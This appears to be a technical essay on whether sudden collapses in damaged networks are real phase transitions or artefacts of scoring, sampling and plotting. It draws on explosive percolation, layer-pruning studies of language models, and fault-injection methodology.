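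At a first-order transition, the outcomes form two separate clusters, because a run usually ends up in one phase or the other. Grassberger, Christensen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Explosive Percolation is Continuous, but with Unusual Finite Size Behavior* that, as the system grows, the valley between the two peaks in the distribution of outcomes should deepen, while the distance between the peaks settles at a positive value equal to the jump. If the peaks converge instead, the transition is continuous. Two clusters at a single system size are therefore not enough to establish a first-order transition. They also appear when a network depends on a single part, and sometimes when researchers train the same network from different random starting points.

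Hysteresis means that a system follows one curve as the control variable rises and another as it falls. It often accompanies first-order transitions, because a system can stay in its old phase past the threshold. Random percolation has no hysteresis, because its clusters depend only on which links are present. Restoring the links in reverse order therefore retraces the same curve.

The same is true of ablation in a network with fixed weights, since switching the neurons back on restores the original network. Hysteresis could appear only if the network kept some trace of the damage, for example because researchers retrained it after each removal. The absence of hysteresis in ordinary ablation is therefore not evidence against a first-order transition.

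### Broken lines and sigmoids

Statistical software can also look for a threshold in a single curve. Change-point regression, in its simplest form, fits one constant level before a breakpoint and another after it. Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint ψ:

y = a + b × q + c × max(0, q − ψ)

The software tries different values of the breakpoint ψ and keeps the one that gives the broken line the smallest squared error. The researcher then compares this fit with that of a single straight line. If the broken line fits much better, the curve bends, but it may not have a singularity, because a broken line also fits a smooth bend better than a straight line does.

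The survival curve of 100 indispensable parts, about exp(−100q), is smooth, but a broken line fits it much better than a straight one. Between q = 0 and q = 5%, the best straight line accounts for 74% of the variation, while a broken line accounts for more than 98% and puts the breakpoint at about 1.4%. The breakpoint moves to 0.8% if the data stop at q = 2%, and to 1.8% if they continue to 10%. A real threshold wouldn't move with the range of the data in this way, so refitting over different ranges is a useful check, although a stable breakpoint doesn't establish a phase transition.

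Researchers also fit sigmoids, S-shaped curves such as

y = A / (1 + exp((q − q₀)/w))

where A is the undamaged score, q₀ is the midpoint and w measures the width of the fall. This function is smooth for every w above zero. A good fit therefore gives the location and steepness of the fall at one size, and it is equally compatible with a crossover and with a rounded phase transition. The fitted widths become informative when a researcher compares them across several sizes, which is the narrowing test again.

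(Segmented regression has another weakness. The software has already searched for the most favourable breakpoint, so an ordinary significance test that treats ψ as fixed in advance finds breaks too easily.)

### Explosive percolation

Even simulations of very large systems can give the wrong answer. *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks* (Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer, 2009) studied networks that grow one link at a time from N unconnected points. In an ordinary random network, each new link joins two random points, and a giant cluster starts to form after about N/2 links. The paper instead drew two random candidate links at each step and kept the one for which the product of the sizes of the two clusters it would join was smaller. This product rule slows the growth of large clusters, so the giant cluster appears only after about 0.888N links, and then very suddenly.

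Achlioptas and colleagues measured how suddenly the largest cluster grows by counting the links needed to take it from √N points to N/2, where N is the number of points in the network. In networks of up to about 60 million points, the count grew only as N^(2/3), so as a fraction of N it shrank as N^(−1/3), apparently towards zero. This is the pattern expected of a discontinuous transition, and they concluded that the transition was discontinuous (reviewed in D'Souza and Nagler, 2015, *Anomalous critical and supercritical phenomena in explosive percolation*).

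Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) disagreed in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They studied a related rule that holds back large clusters even more strongly, and calculated that the giant cluster grows as δ^β, where δ is the number of links per point added since the threshold and β is about 1/18. Because β is so small, δ must shrink by a factor of 262,144 to halve the cluster. They estimated that in a network of 10¹⁸ points, the first link after the threshold would produce a giant cluster containing about a tenth of all points.

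They also simulated a network of two billion points and fitted curves with and without a jump. A continuous curve fitted better than one with a jump of 0.3, but the data were still consistent with a jump of up to 0.05. Da Costa and colleagues concluded that no analysis of such a curve could determine whether there was a jump.

Their own argument was not a proof either. Riordan and Warnke (2011) point out in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* that it covered one particular rule and assumed from the start that the transition was continuous. Riordan and Warnke then proved that there is no jump under the product rule, or under any other rule that chooses among a fixed number of random points at each step.

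Their proof uses two observations. First, if a fixed share of the N points sits in clusters of at least k points, a giant cluster must form within roughly N/k further steps. This is because in a fixed share of steps, all the randomly drawn points fall in these clusters and the rule has to merge some of them, which can happen only about N/k times before the clusters run out. Second, a cluster of about k points has a fair chance of surviving N/k steps untouched, because each step rarely picks one of its points.

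Suppose there were a jump. Then for any large k, many points would have to be in clusters of at least k points roughly N/k steps before it. If most of these points were in clusters of between k and 1,000k points, many of those clusters would survive until the threshold. This can't happen for one range of sizes after another, because the surviving clusters would together contain more points than the network has. So for large enough k, most of these points must already be in clusters of more than 1,000k points. But then a giant cluster would form within about N/(1,000k) steps, long before the supposed jump, which is a contradiction.

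The simulations had misled people because β is so small. Grassberger and colleagues estimate it at 0.086 for the product rule. If the giant cluster's share is δ^β, it reaches one half when δ is about 0.0003. At 60 million points, N^(−1/3) is about 0.0026, roughly eight times that value. This comparison is rough because it sets the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, but it suggests that the networks were still too small for the narrowing to stop. D'Souza and Nagler consider the largest increase caused by a single link a clearer test. For the product rule, this increase shrinks as N^(−0.065), so halving it takes a network about 43,000 times larger.

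Other tests were misleading for the same reason. Grassberger and colleagues simulated four explosive models with up to 67 million points and found two clearly separated peaks in the size of the largest cluster. The valley between the peaks deepened as the networks grew, as it would at a first-order transition. The distance between the peaks also increases with size at first, and then decreases very slowly. Zhu and colleagues recount a similar dispute, in which one team inferred a jump from hysteresis in a grid version of the model and another team then showed that the hysteresis disappears in the limit of infinite size.

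The two peaks came from combining runs that connected at slightly different moments, so at a given number of links, some runs already had a giant cluster and others did not. In *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble*, Li, Wang and Deng (2023) instead measured each run from the step at which its own largest cluster grew most. The two peaks merged, and the curves for different sizes collapsed onto one, as the standard formula predicts.

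More runs wouldn't have solved the problem, because the scatter between runs grows relative to the width of the transition as the size N increases. The moment of transition varies between runs by an amount that shrinks as N^(−0.5), while the transition within each run narrows faster, as N^(−0.74). Earlier researchers had also mistaken the exponent of the scatter for that of the transition, after it gave a somewhat better data collapse than the correct exponent.

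Some similar models do have real jumps. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011), in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes*, proved that a jump occurs when each link joins a completely random point to one from a restricted set. Simulations alone could not reliably distinguish such a model from the product rule. Mathematicians could do so only because the rules were simple enough to analyse, and nobody has comparable equations for a trained language model.

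### Are wider networks larger copies of one system?

Finite-size scaling assumes that systems of different sizes differ only in size. A percolation grid with 1,000 points per side follows the same rules as one with 100. Trained networks may not meet this condition. A wider model may need a different learning rate or more training data, and it may learn a different solution to the task. If its degradation curve is steeper, the cause could be its training rather than its size.

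It is also unclear what should count as L. Developers can enlarge a network by widening its layers or adding more of them, and these changes may not affect its redundancy equally. Whichever measure they choose, the available range may be small. If the band narrowed in proportion to one over the square root of the number of layers, it would be only 37% narrower in Gromov and colleagues' largest model than in their smallest, and other differences between the models could easily hide that change.

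One could reply that physicists don't compare exact copies either. Two random networks of different sizes have no links in common, but they are comparable because the same rule generates them. Newman and Ziff, for instance, fill the links of a grid in a new random order in each run and average over many runs. Researchers could likewise treat a fixed training recipe as the rule, train several neural networks of each size from different random seeds, and damage each one in many random orders. They could then compare the averages and the spread at each size, as in percolation.

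This reply partly works, but how well depends on the design of the experiment. Removing random sets of units from one trained network shows how much the result depends on which units are missing, but researchers need several training seeds to find out whether another network from the same recipe would behave the same way. They also need a wide range of network sizes, which neither kind of repetition can replace. The recipe must specify how the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training change with width, because different choices could produce different families of networks, some with a threshold and some without.

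The reply is also much weaker for targeted damage. If researchers rank the neurons and remove the most important ones first, the result depends on their search as well as on the network, and a search that works well in a small model may miss important neurons in a large one. Comparisons across sizes are easier to interpret with random removal. Even with random removal, it helps to align the runs at their own points of collapse before averaging, as Li, Wang and Deng did, because averaging networks that each fail abruptly at a different level of damage can produce a curve that declines gradually.

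## Sharp drops created by the scoring rule

The physicists' tests assume that the score follows the state of the system. Researchers usually score language models with rules that reduce many small differences to right or wrong, and such rules can make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse.

### An argument about growing models

The best-known argument of this kind is about models that get better. Some abilities seem to be absent from small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones, and researchers call them emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disputed this reading in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They attributed the jumps to non-linear or discontinuous scores rather than to a fundamental change in larger models, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*,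 summarise the claim. The argument needs three premises:

1. As a model grows, the error it makes on each token falls smoothly.
2. The benchmark score is a non-linear or discontinuous function of that error.
3. Nothing else that affects the score changes abruptly at the same size.

If all three hold, the jump comes from the score and should disappear when researchers rescore the same models with a measure that follows per-token error more closely. However, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that, by Schaeffer's own count, 8% of the most abruptly improving datasets in one large benchmark collection stayed abrupt after rescoring.

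The simplest example is exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a 30-token answer scores p³⁰ on average. A per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives 0.74, 0.95 gives 0.21 and 0.90 gives 0.04. Lowering per-token accuracy by nine percentage points, from 0.99 to 0.90, therefore lowers the benchmark score by 70 percentage points. The same formula gives the reliability of a series system with 30 components, so exact matching makes the output behave like a series system even if nothing inside the model works that way.

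A series system has no plateau, because its reliability falls fastest at the start. Exact-match scores can still hold steady and then drop if the per-token error starts tiny and grows by a constant factor with each unit of damage. The error barely affects the score at first, then makes most answers wrong within a few more units of damage.

The second premise carries over to damaged models because the scoring rules are the same, but the first may not. For growing models, the first premise rests on the empirical law that, with a fixed amount of training data, the loss falls towards a floor as a power of model size. No comparable law covers removal. Training fits each larger model to the data, whereas removing a layer gives the remaining layers inputs they never received in training. The damaged model's loss may rise smoothly or jump, so researchers have to measure it. The third premise is also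 less secure, because once a damaged model starts repeating itself, its errors are no longer independent from one token to the next.

### When a small margin changes sign

Multiple-choice scores contain a step even if the answer is a single token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the option with the highest logit usually counts as the model's answer. The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The answer is right if the margin is above zero, so a small drop in the margin can change the score on a question from 1 to 0.

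Suppose only two options have substantial probability, and damage lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.2. The correct option's share of their combined probability falls from 55% to 45%, while the score falls from 1 to 0.

Averaging over many questions softens this step, because their margins reach zero at different levels of damage. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution and removing each 10% of the layers lowers every margin by one unit. If the standard deviation is 0.5, accuracy falls from 90% to 50% as about 6% of the layers are removed. If it is 2, the same fall takes about 26%. The scoring rule therefore makes a benchmark curve sharp only if most questions have similar margins, or if something pushes many margins across zero together.

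### Perplexity and its moving elbow

Perplexity has no step, but it exaggerates large losses because it is the exponential of the loss. Suppose the loss starts at 2 nats and rises by 1 nat with every 10% of layers removed. Perplexity then rises from 7 to about 1,100 at 50% removed and 22,000 at 80%. On a graph with a linear vertical axis, the loss is a straight line, but perplexity looks flat until half the layers are gone and then rises steeply.

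The elbow's position depends on the range of the horizontal axis. Perplexity passes 5% of its final height at 50% if the axis ends at 80%, but at 20% if the axis ends at 50%. A logarithmic vertical axis removes the elbow.

A large rise in perplexity can still reflect a real loss of performance. The two-thousandfold increase that Qin and colleagues reported after silencing three neurons is a rise of at least 7.6 nats in cross-entropy, which is a severe failure on either scale.

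### Accuracy and loss after removing layers

Layer removal gives the most direct comparison of scores on damaged models. Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. All seven showed the plateau and drop described earlier for the Llama 2 models, but the non-Llama models dropped sooner: Mistral-7B after losing 35% of its layers, Phi-2 after 25% and the Qwen models after 20%. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gave similar curves.

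Their loss measurements on ordinary web text also followed the Llama 2 pattern. Without healing, loss showed a "sharp(ish)" rise at about the same fractions of layers removed, and with healing it rose slowly and linearly. In the largest Llama 2 model, the healed loss continued this slow rise until at least 80% of the layers were removed, while accuracy collapsed between 40% and 50%.

Gromov and colleagues note that the healed curves are consistent with Schaeffer's argument. They also ask, but do not answer, why healing removes the transition from the loss but not from the accuracy. The healed models may get worse at exam questions gradually, and the accuracy score may not show this until many margins change sign. Alternatively, the models may lose this ability abruptly, but predicting web text hardly requires it.

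We cannot use the web-text loss to tell which of these explanations is right, because it is an average over all tokens. If one token in 500 depends on a particular ability, and the loss on those tokens jumps by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.01 nats. Du and colleagues point out that even in undamaged models, the probability of a correct answer depends on the loss for that answer given that question, which need not equal the average loss on training text. Healing widens the gap between the two losses, because Gromov and colleagues retrained their models on 164 or 328 million tokens from the same web corpus they used to measure the loss. It would be better to track the probability that the healed models give to the correct option on the exam questions.

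The results for the unhealed models are harder to explain as an artefact, because their loss also rises, and loss isn't calculated by marking answers right or wrong. The plateau also depends on the task. The largest Llama 2 model got worse with any amount of pruning on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, and on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. HellaSwag has four options per question, like MMLU, so a multiple-choice score doesn't produce a plateau and a drop by itself.

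### Decision margins in pruned models

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* measures the decision margin directly after every layer, treating each layer's output as if it came from the model's last layer. The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, averaged over all questions in a benchmark.

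In undamaged models, the decision margin is negative in the early layers and then abruptly turns positive. On the paper's main tasks, this happened around layer 18 in Llama3-8B and layer 19 in Llama2-7B, which have 32 layers each, and around layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The paper calls the layers before this change the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

This abrupt change occurs across the layers of one network, whereas a degradation curve plots performance against damage. As the researchers removed more layers from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the margin at the final layer fell monotonically until it became negative, then stayed negative. According to the paper, accuracy collapses at the point where the margin can no longer turn positive. A threshold in the score would produce this pattern if the margin fell gradually. But a monotonic fall can also be steep, so the result is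 also compatible with a sudden internal change.

A negative average margin is also less informative than it sounds, because even a model that assigns random logits to four options has one. The margin compares the correct option's logit with the highest of the other three. Llama2-7B, whose accuracy on HellaSwag was very low even before pruning, had a negative margin at every layer on that task.

The paper favours a structural explanation. Pruning can remove much of the decisive phase without serious harm, but once it reaches the silent phase, too few layers remain for the margin to turn positive. Several findings support this. Small random disturbances reduced the margin much more in the silent phase than in the decisive phase, although an early disturbance also passes through more layers. After half of Llama3-8B's layers were removed, the overall contents of its last remaining layer still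 resembled layer 24 of the intact model, but its representation of the answer token resembled only layer 9. This comparison uses a continuous measure, so the damage was not confined to the accuracy score. But the model had already collapsed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the change was gradual or abrupt.

The table shows how removing single layers affects the accuracy of Llama3-8B, in per cent, on three tasks with four options and two tasks with two options.

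| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge (4) | HellaSwag (4) | MMLU (4) | BoolQ (2) | PIQA (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72.3 | 47.4 | 57.0 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| 19 | 82.7 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 77.8 | 79.5 |

Removing layer 17 does great harm on the four-option tasks but hardly any on the two-option tasks, BoolQ and PIQA. The layer may therefore help the model choose among several labelled options rather than serve as a general bottleneck for decisions. If so, part of the collapse is due to the answer format.

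The options that collapsed models chose also suggest that the scoring rule contributed to the sharp drop. Heavily pruned models picked the same option for most questions. A growing preference for one letter would push many margins across zero at similar levels of damage, so accuracy could fall sharply even if the preference grew slowly. The paper doesn't test this possible mechanism separately.

Fine-tuning partly restored the change of sign in Llama3-8B after the model had lost 12 of its 32 layers (37.5%), but not after it had lost 13 (40.6%). The paper also reports a correlation of −0.96 between the depth at which the margin turns positive and the fraction of layers a model can lose. This correlation is based on only three models, two of which turn positive at almost the same depth, so it probably reflects mainly the difference between Qwen3-4B and the two Llama models.

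### From logits to generated text

Multiple-choice scores can also make the plateau look safer than it is. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions with tasks in which the model has to write its answer. The study removed either eight attention parts or eight feed-forward parts from Mistral-7B. The table gives average scores in per cent, plus the score on GSM8K, one of the writing tasks.

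| Mistral-7B | Multiple choice | Written answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 attention parts removed | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| 8 feed-forward parts removed | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

He and colleagues trace the difference partly to softmax. If pruning changes the logits by Δz, the output distribution moves by about

KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in nats how far apart the old and new distributions are. The variance gives more weight to tokens that were already likely, and T is the temperature, a number by which the model divides the logits before applying softmax. To compare the logits themselves, the researchers used the angle between the old and new lists of logits:

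1 − cosine similarity ≈ ‖Δz⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²)

where Δz⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to the original list z.

Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, a typical logit has a size of 5, and pruning adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5. With T = 1, the first formula gives 0.125 nats, a noticeable shift in the probabilities. The second gives 0.005, so the two lists of logits point in almost the same direction. The second formula divides the change by the overall size of the logits, whereas the first uses its absolute size.

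The contrast between robust logits and fragile probabilities therefore depends partly on the measure. Adding the same constant to every logit in two lists can bring their cosine similarity close to 1, but leaves all probabilities unchanged. Both formulas are smooth, and doubling Δz quadruples both results, so softmax can magnify damage but doesn't create a threshold in these formulas.

Generation can produce a sharper change because the model's output becomes part of its input. He and colleagues found that the outputs of the pruned and intact models were still similar at the first generated token, when both models had received only the same prompt. Once the models generate different tokens, they continue from different texts, and their outputs diverge much further. Qwen-2.5-7B still solved a simple arithmetic problem with four feed-forward parts removed, but with eight removed it repeated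 the words "and your" until the end. The generated text collapses whatever the scoring rule, but nothing in the experiment requires a phase transition to explain this.

Multiple-choice tests miss most of this because they stop after one token and compare only the listed options. He et al. found that the option letters were usually not among the model's most likely tokens, whose probabilities shifted more. A model can therefore rank B above A, C and D while most of its probability is on tokens that don't answer the question.

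### Tipping points under continuous scores

Two studies of training are evidence against the view that sudden changes disappear under a continuous score. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at regular intervals on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as the training loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and their two Chinese counterparts, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

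Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. The tipping point still appeared with both measures. The Brier score had already improved before that point, but they argue that this wasn't real progress. A model can halve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions if it switches from always choosing A with certainty to giving each option 25%. The first scores 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly distributed, and the second scores 0.75.

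This is good evidence against the claim that scoring by accuracy created the tipping point on these two benchmarks. But the tipping point is a bend, after which performance climbs gradually. At a phase transition that depends on model size, the bend should also sharpen as the models grow. Instead, the curves of the three models coincide when plotted against the loss, even though the largest has 21 times as many parameters as the smallest.

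The result doesn't directly apply to pruning either. In Du's models, the loss largely determines the exam score, but Gromov's Llama 2 models score at chance after losing more than about half their layers, even though healing brought their loss back to near its original level.

In one experiment on how results vary between training runs, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, using different random seeds, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. To check whether exact matching was responsible, the researchers replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the two clusters remained. This loss is a close continuous counterpart to exact matching, because a model that always picks its most likely token is certain to answer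 correctly if every token has a loss below 0.69 nats (a probability above one half).

They found the same with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, some runs scored close to zero on MMLU because the model had not learned the required answer format, while others reached 25% or more. The loss on the answers also fell into separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). With 5% exam questions, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy score.

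The clusters largely separate models that learned the answer format from models that didn't, so they may be a poor measure of exam knowledge. But the differences between models are real, and they remain when accuracy is replaced with loss. Neither study measured how a network's performance falls as damage increases, but together they show that a result can still be abrupt when the score is continuous.

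### Why a smooth score is not enough

Different smooth metrics give curves of different shapes, so the advice to "use a smooth metric" is incomplete. Suppose the log-odds of the correct token, ln(p/(1 − p)), start at 6 and fall by 2 with every 10% of layers removed. The table shows this decline in four ways.

| Layers removed | Log-odds | Probability | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
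| 0% | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 40% | −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 50% | −4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 56 |
| 60% | −6 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 404 |

The log-odds fall in a straight line. The probability stays level and then falls steeply, the loss bends near 30%, and perplexity seems to shoot up at the end. All four curves are smooth, and each can be calculated exactly from any other. Even a bend in the loss, such as the one in Gromov's unhealed models, therefore does not by itself establish a sudden internal change.

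The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described a similar problem in a 1978 paper on interpreting interactions in memory experiments. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Some interactions are removable, meaning they disappear when the researcher stretches or compresses the measurement scale without changing the order of the results.

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, removing either of two layers raises it to 20, and removing both raises it to 40. Measured by perplexity, the second removal does twice as much damage as the first, which suggests that each layer can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Measured by loss, each removal adds 0.69 nats and there is no interaction. A claim that damage accelerates also depends on the choice of scale, so it needs an independent reason to prefer one.

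No such rescaling can remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. The experiments on Llama3-8B probably contain an example. The model scores 68.5% on HellaSwag without layer 16, 47.4% without layer 17, and 50.1% without both. If the intact model scores at least 71.9%, as the model without layer 19 does, then removing layer 16 alone lowers the score by at least 3.4 points. Removing it raises the score when layer 17 is already gone, so the two layers would interact on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

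A true jump also remains a jump when the score is rescaled, as long as the new scale is continuous and keeps different values distinct, because the gap in the possible values remains. The narrowing test gives the same result on every such scale. If the range of damage between any two intermediate scores shrinks to zero on one scale as networks grow, it does so on all of them.

Averaging can hide a real change even when the score is smooth. In Zhao's addition experiment, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain model size. The average over all runs rose much more gradually because the share of successful runs grew steadily, and it fell between the scores of failed and successful models, where few individual models scored. Researchers who damage many networks should therefore show individual curves as well as the average. They should also show results for each task,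 since an average over tasks can hide the loss of a single ability.

The best score depends on the question being asked. If a program can use a 30-token command only when every token is correct, exact match is the right measure of the model's reliability, and a sharp drop in that score is a practical problem for the operator. The drop becomes a metric artefact if a researcher takes it as evidence of an equally sharp change inside the model.

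### Changing the answer length

A simple check is to test the same damaged models with a different answer length or scoring rule and see whether the drop occurs at a different level of damage. Suppose the per-token error rate is 0.01% in the intact model and doubles with every 5% of layers removed. If errors are independent, the exact-match score falls as follows.

| Answer length | 90% correct at | 50% correct at | 10% correct at |
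|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 42% removed | 55% removed | 62% removed |
| 30 tokens | 26% removed | 39% removed | 48% removed |
| 300 tokens | 9% removed | 23% removed | 31% removed |

The drop spans about 20% of the layers in each case, but it occurs roughly 16 percentage points earlier with each tenfold increase in answer length. The model therefore has no critical level of damage independent of answer length.

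Now suppose per-token accuracy stays at 99.9% until 40% of the layers have been removed, then falls abruptly to 10%. Just before the collapse, exact-match scores are 99.7% for three-token answers, 97% for 30 tokens and 74% for 300. Just after it, all three are close to zero. The longest answers score lower from the start, but the drop occurs at 40% of layers removed for every answer length.

The effect of answer length is easier to isolate by varying the length on the same kind of question, for example by scoring only the first few tokens of each answer, than by comparing benchmarks that also differ in other ways. Gromov and colleagues tested a version of MMLU in which the largest Llama 2 model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy started at 43%, compared with 69% on the direct version, but had a similar plateau. On GSM8K, which also requires written reasoning, accuracy declined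 from the first removals. The number of generated tokens can't explain this difference on its own. The tasks demand different skills, and neither benchmark requires every token of the reasoning to match a fixed text.

The equivalent check for multiple-choice questions is to plot the average margin and the probability of the correct option alongside accuracy, and to record the total probability the model gives to the options. If the margin declines steadily through the point where accuracy collapses, the scoring rule accounts for much of the sharpness. If the margin also falls abruptly, the rule is not the main cause. The plateau needs the same check, since removing eight attention parts from Mistral-7B did not lower its multiple-choice accuracy but cut its average score on written answers by two fifths.

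## Sharp drops created by how faults are chosen, counted and plotted

A degradation curve can mislead even when its score closely follows the model's behaviour, because researchers also choose which faults to inject, how many runs to make at each level of damage and what to put on the horizontal axis. These choices can move, sharpen or hide a drop.

### The fault space

The fault space is the set of all places and times at which a fault could occur. For bit flips in memory, it is a grid with a row for each bit and a column for each processor cycle. Schirmeier and colleagues give an example with 9 bits and 12 cycles, or 108 points. Their program writes one byte in cycle 4 and reads it in cycle 11. A flip in a given bit of that byte has the same effect whenever it occurs between the write and the read, so one experiment per bit covers seven points. Flips at all other points have no effect,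 because the program overwrites the bit or never reads it, so eight experiments cover the whole grid.

The shortcut is safe only if the researcher weights each result by the number of points it stands for. If four of the eight experiments end in failure, and each failure stands for seven points, then 28 of the 108 points are harmful, or 26%. Without the weights, the researcher would conclude that half of all flips are harmful. In two real test programs, leaving out the weights changed the result by 9 to 33 percentage points.

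Sampling can introduce the same bias. If a researcher picks groups of equivalent points with equal probability, instead of picking points from the whole grid, a value that stays in memory for seven cycles counts as much as one that stays there for seven million. *TreeFI* (2026) reduces the number of injections into a neural network by grouping a layer's values into ranges that respond similarly to bit flips. Any such grouping also needs weights that reflect the size of each group.

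### Why fault coverage misleads

Engineers often summarise a fault-injection campaign by its fault coverage, the share of injected faults that do no harm. If F of N injections end in failure,

coverage = 1 − F/N

Schirmeier and colleagues use a tiny program to show why coverage is unsuitable for comparing programs. The program stores the letters of the word "Hi" and then sends them to an output. It runs for 8 cycles and uses 16 bits, so its fault space has 128 points. Of these, 48 lead to a wrong output, which gives a coverage of 62.5%. When they add four instructions that do nothing at the start of the program, the fault space grows to 192 points and coverage rises to 75%, although the same 48 points are still harmful. Adding enough of these instructions would bring coverage arbitrarily close to 100%.

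Leaving out faults that the program never reads, as some researchers do, doesn't solve this problem, because a designer could replace the idle instructions with ones that read the two letters and discard them.

The alternative is to count harmful points. If each bit flips with a tiny probability g per cycle and the fault space has w points, a run suffers a fault with a probability of about g × w. If F of the w points are harmful, the fault causes a failure with probability F/w. Therefore

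P(failure) ≈ g × w × F/w = g × F

and the size of the fault space cancels out. A researcher who has tested only a sample can estimate F by multiplying w by the share of failures in the sample. The formula assumes that two faults almost never strike the same run, so it doesn't describe heavy damage.

The difference matters in practice. The table gives results for two test programs before and after adding checksums and duplicate copies of important data.

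| Program | Coverage before | Coverage after | Harmful points before | Harmful points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2 | 87.97% | 99.99% | 5.08 × 10¹¹ | 3.15 × 10⁸ |
| SYNC2 | 87.07% | 98.76% | 8.55 × 10⁷ | 5.02 × 10⁸ |

Coverage improved in both programs, but the protection made SYNC2 almost six times more likely to fail. The protected version takes 32 times as long to run and uses nearly twice as much memory, so its fault space is 61 times as large, while the share of that space in which a fault is harmful fell only about tenfold.

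Schuster, Ulbrich and colleagues (2017) report a similar effect from 396 campaigns in *Demystifying Soft-Error Mitigation by Control-Flow Checking*. Control-flow checking detects when a fault makes a program jump to the wrong instruction. The technique looked much less effective once they counted the extra memory and running time it needs, and they warn that in many cases it may even make a system more vulnerable.

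### Idle units in a network

Ablation studies can run into the same problem. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons breaks down if it loses any one of 100 critical neurons. Removing one neuron at random is harmless 90% of the time. Adding 1,000 idle neurons raises this to 95%, although the same 100 neurons are still indispensable.

| | 1,000 neurons | 2,000 neurons, half of them idle |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless single removals | 90% | 95% |
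| Survival after 10 random removals | 35% | 60% |
| Survival after removing a random 1% | 35% | 36% |

Whether the larger network is more robust depends on how faults are chosen. If every neuron fails with the same probability, the extra neurons add failures, but the larger network survives exactly as often as the smaller one. If a test removes ten neurons regardless of network size, the larger network survives more often because some of the removed neurons are idle. Its curve therefore falls about half as fast when plotted against the number of neurons removed, but the two curves almost coincide when plotted against the fraction removed.

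### How many runs a curve needs

If F of N runs end in failure, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the failure probability is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), with p̂ = F/N

The multiplier for 99% confidence is 2.58, compared with 1.96 for 95%. *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2021) gives a margin of 2.88 percentage points at 99% confidence, based on 2,000 faults injected into each of five processor components for each program. This is the widest the margin can be with that many faults, and it applies at a failure rate of 50%. At a failure rate of 2%, the margin narrows to 0.8 points, but that is still 40% of the rate itself.

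Many studies use few runs. Porpodas (2019), in *ZOFI*, repeated campaigns of 50 to 6,400 runs ten times each and concluded that a single 50-run campaign is unreliable. At a true failure rate of 30%, two neighbouring points on a curve with 50 runs each will differ by more than 18 percentage points by chance about one time in twenty, even if the extra damage between them has no effect. A curve with twenty points therefore has a good chance of containing a step that is only noise.

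Measuring rare failures takes many more runs. If none of N runs fails, the true failure probability may still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. A researcher needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once. Estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes nearly 4 million runs.

Too few runs can also create an apparent threshold. If each removed neuron adds a 0.01% risk of catastrophic failure, the risk rises steadily from the first neuron. The table gives the probability that a researcher sees at least one failure.

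| Neurons removed | True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 20 runs | Chance of seeing a failure in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 86% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 86% | 100% |

With 20 runs per level, failures first appear after the network has lost several hundred neurons, but with 2,000 runs they appear after it has lost about ten. A real threshold would not depend on the number of runs.

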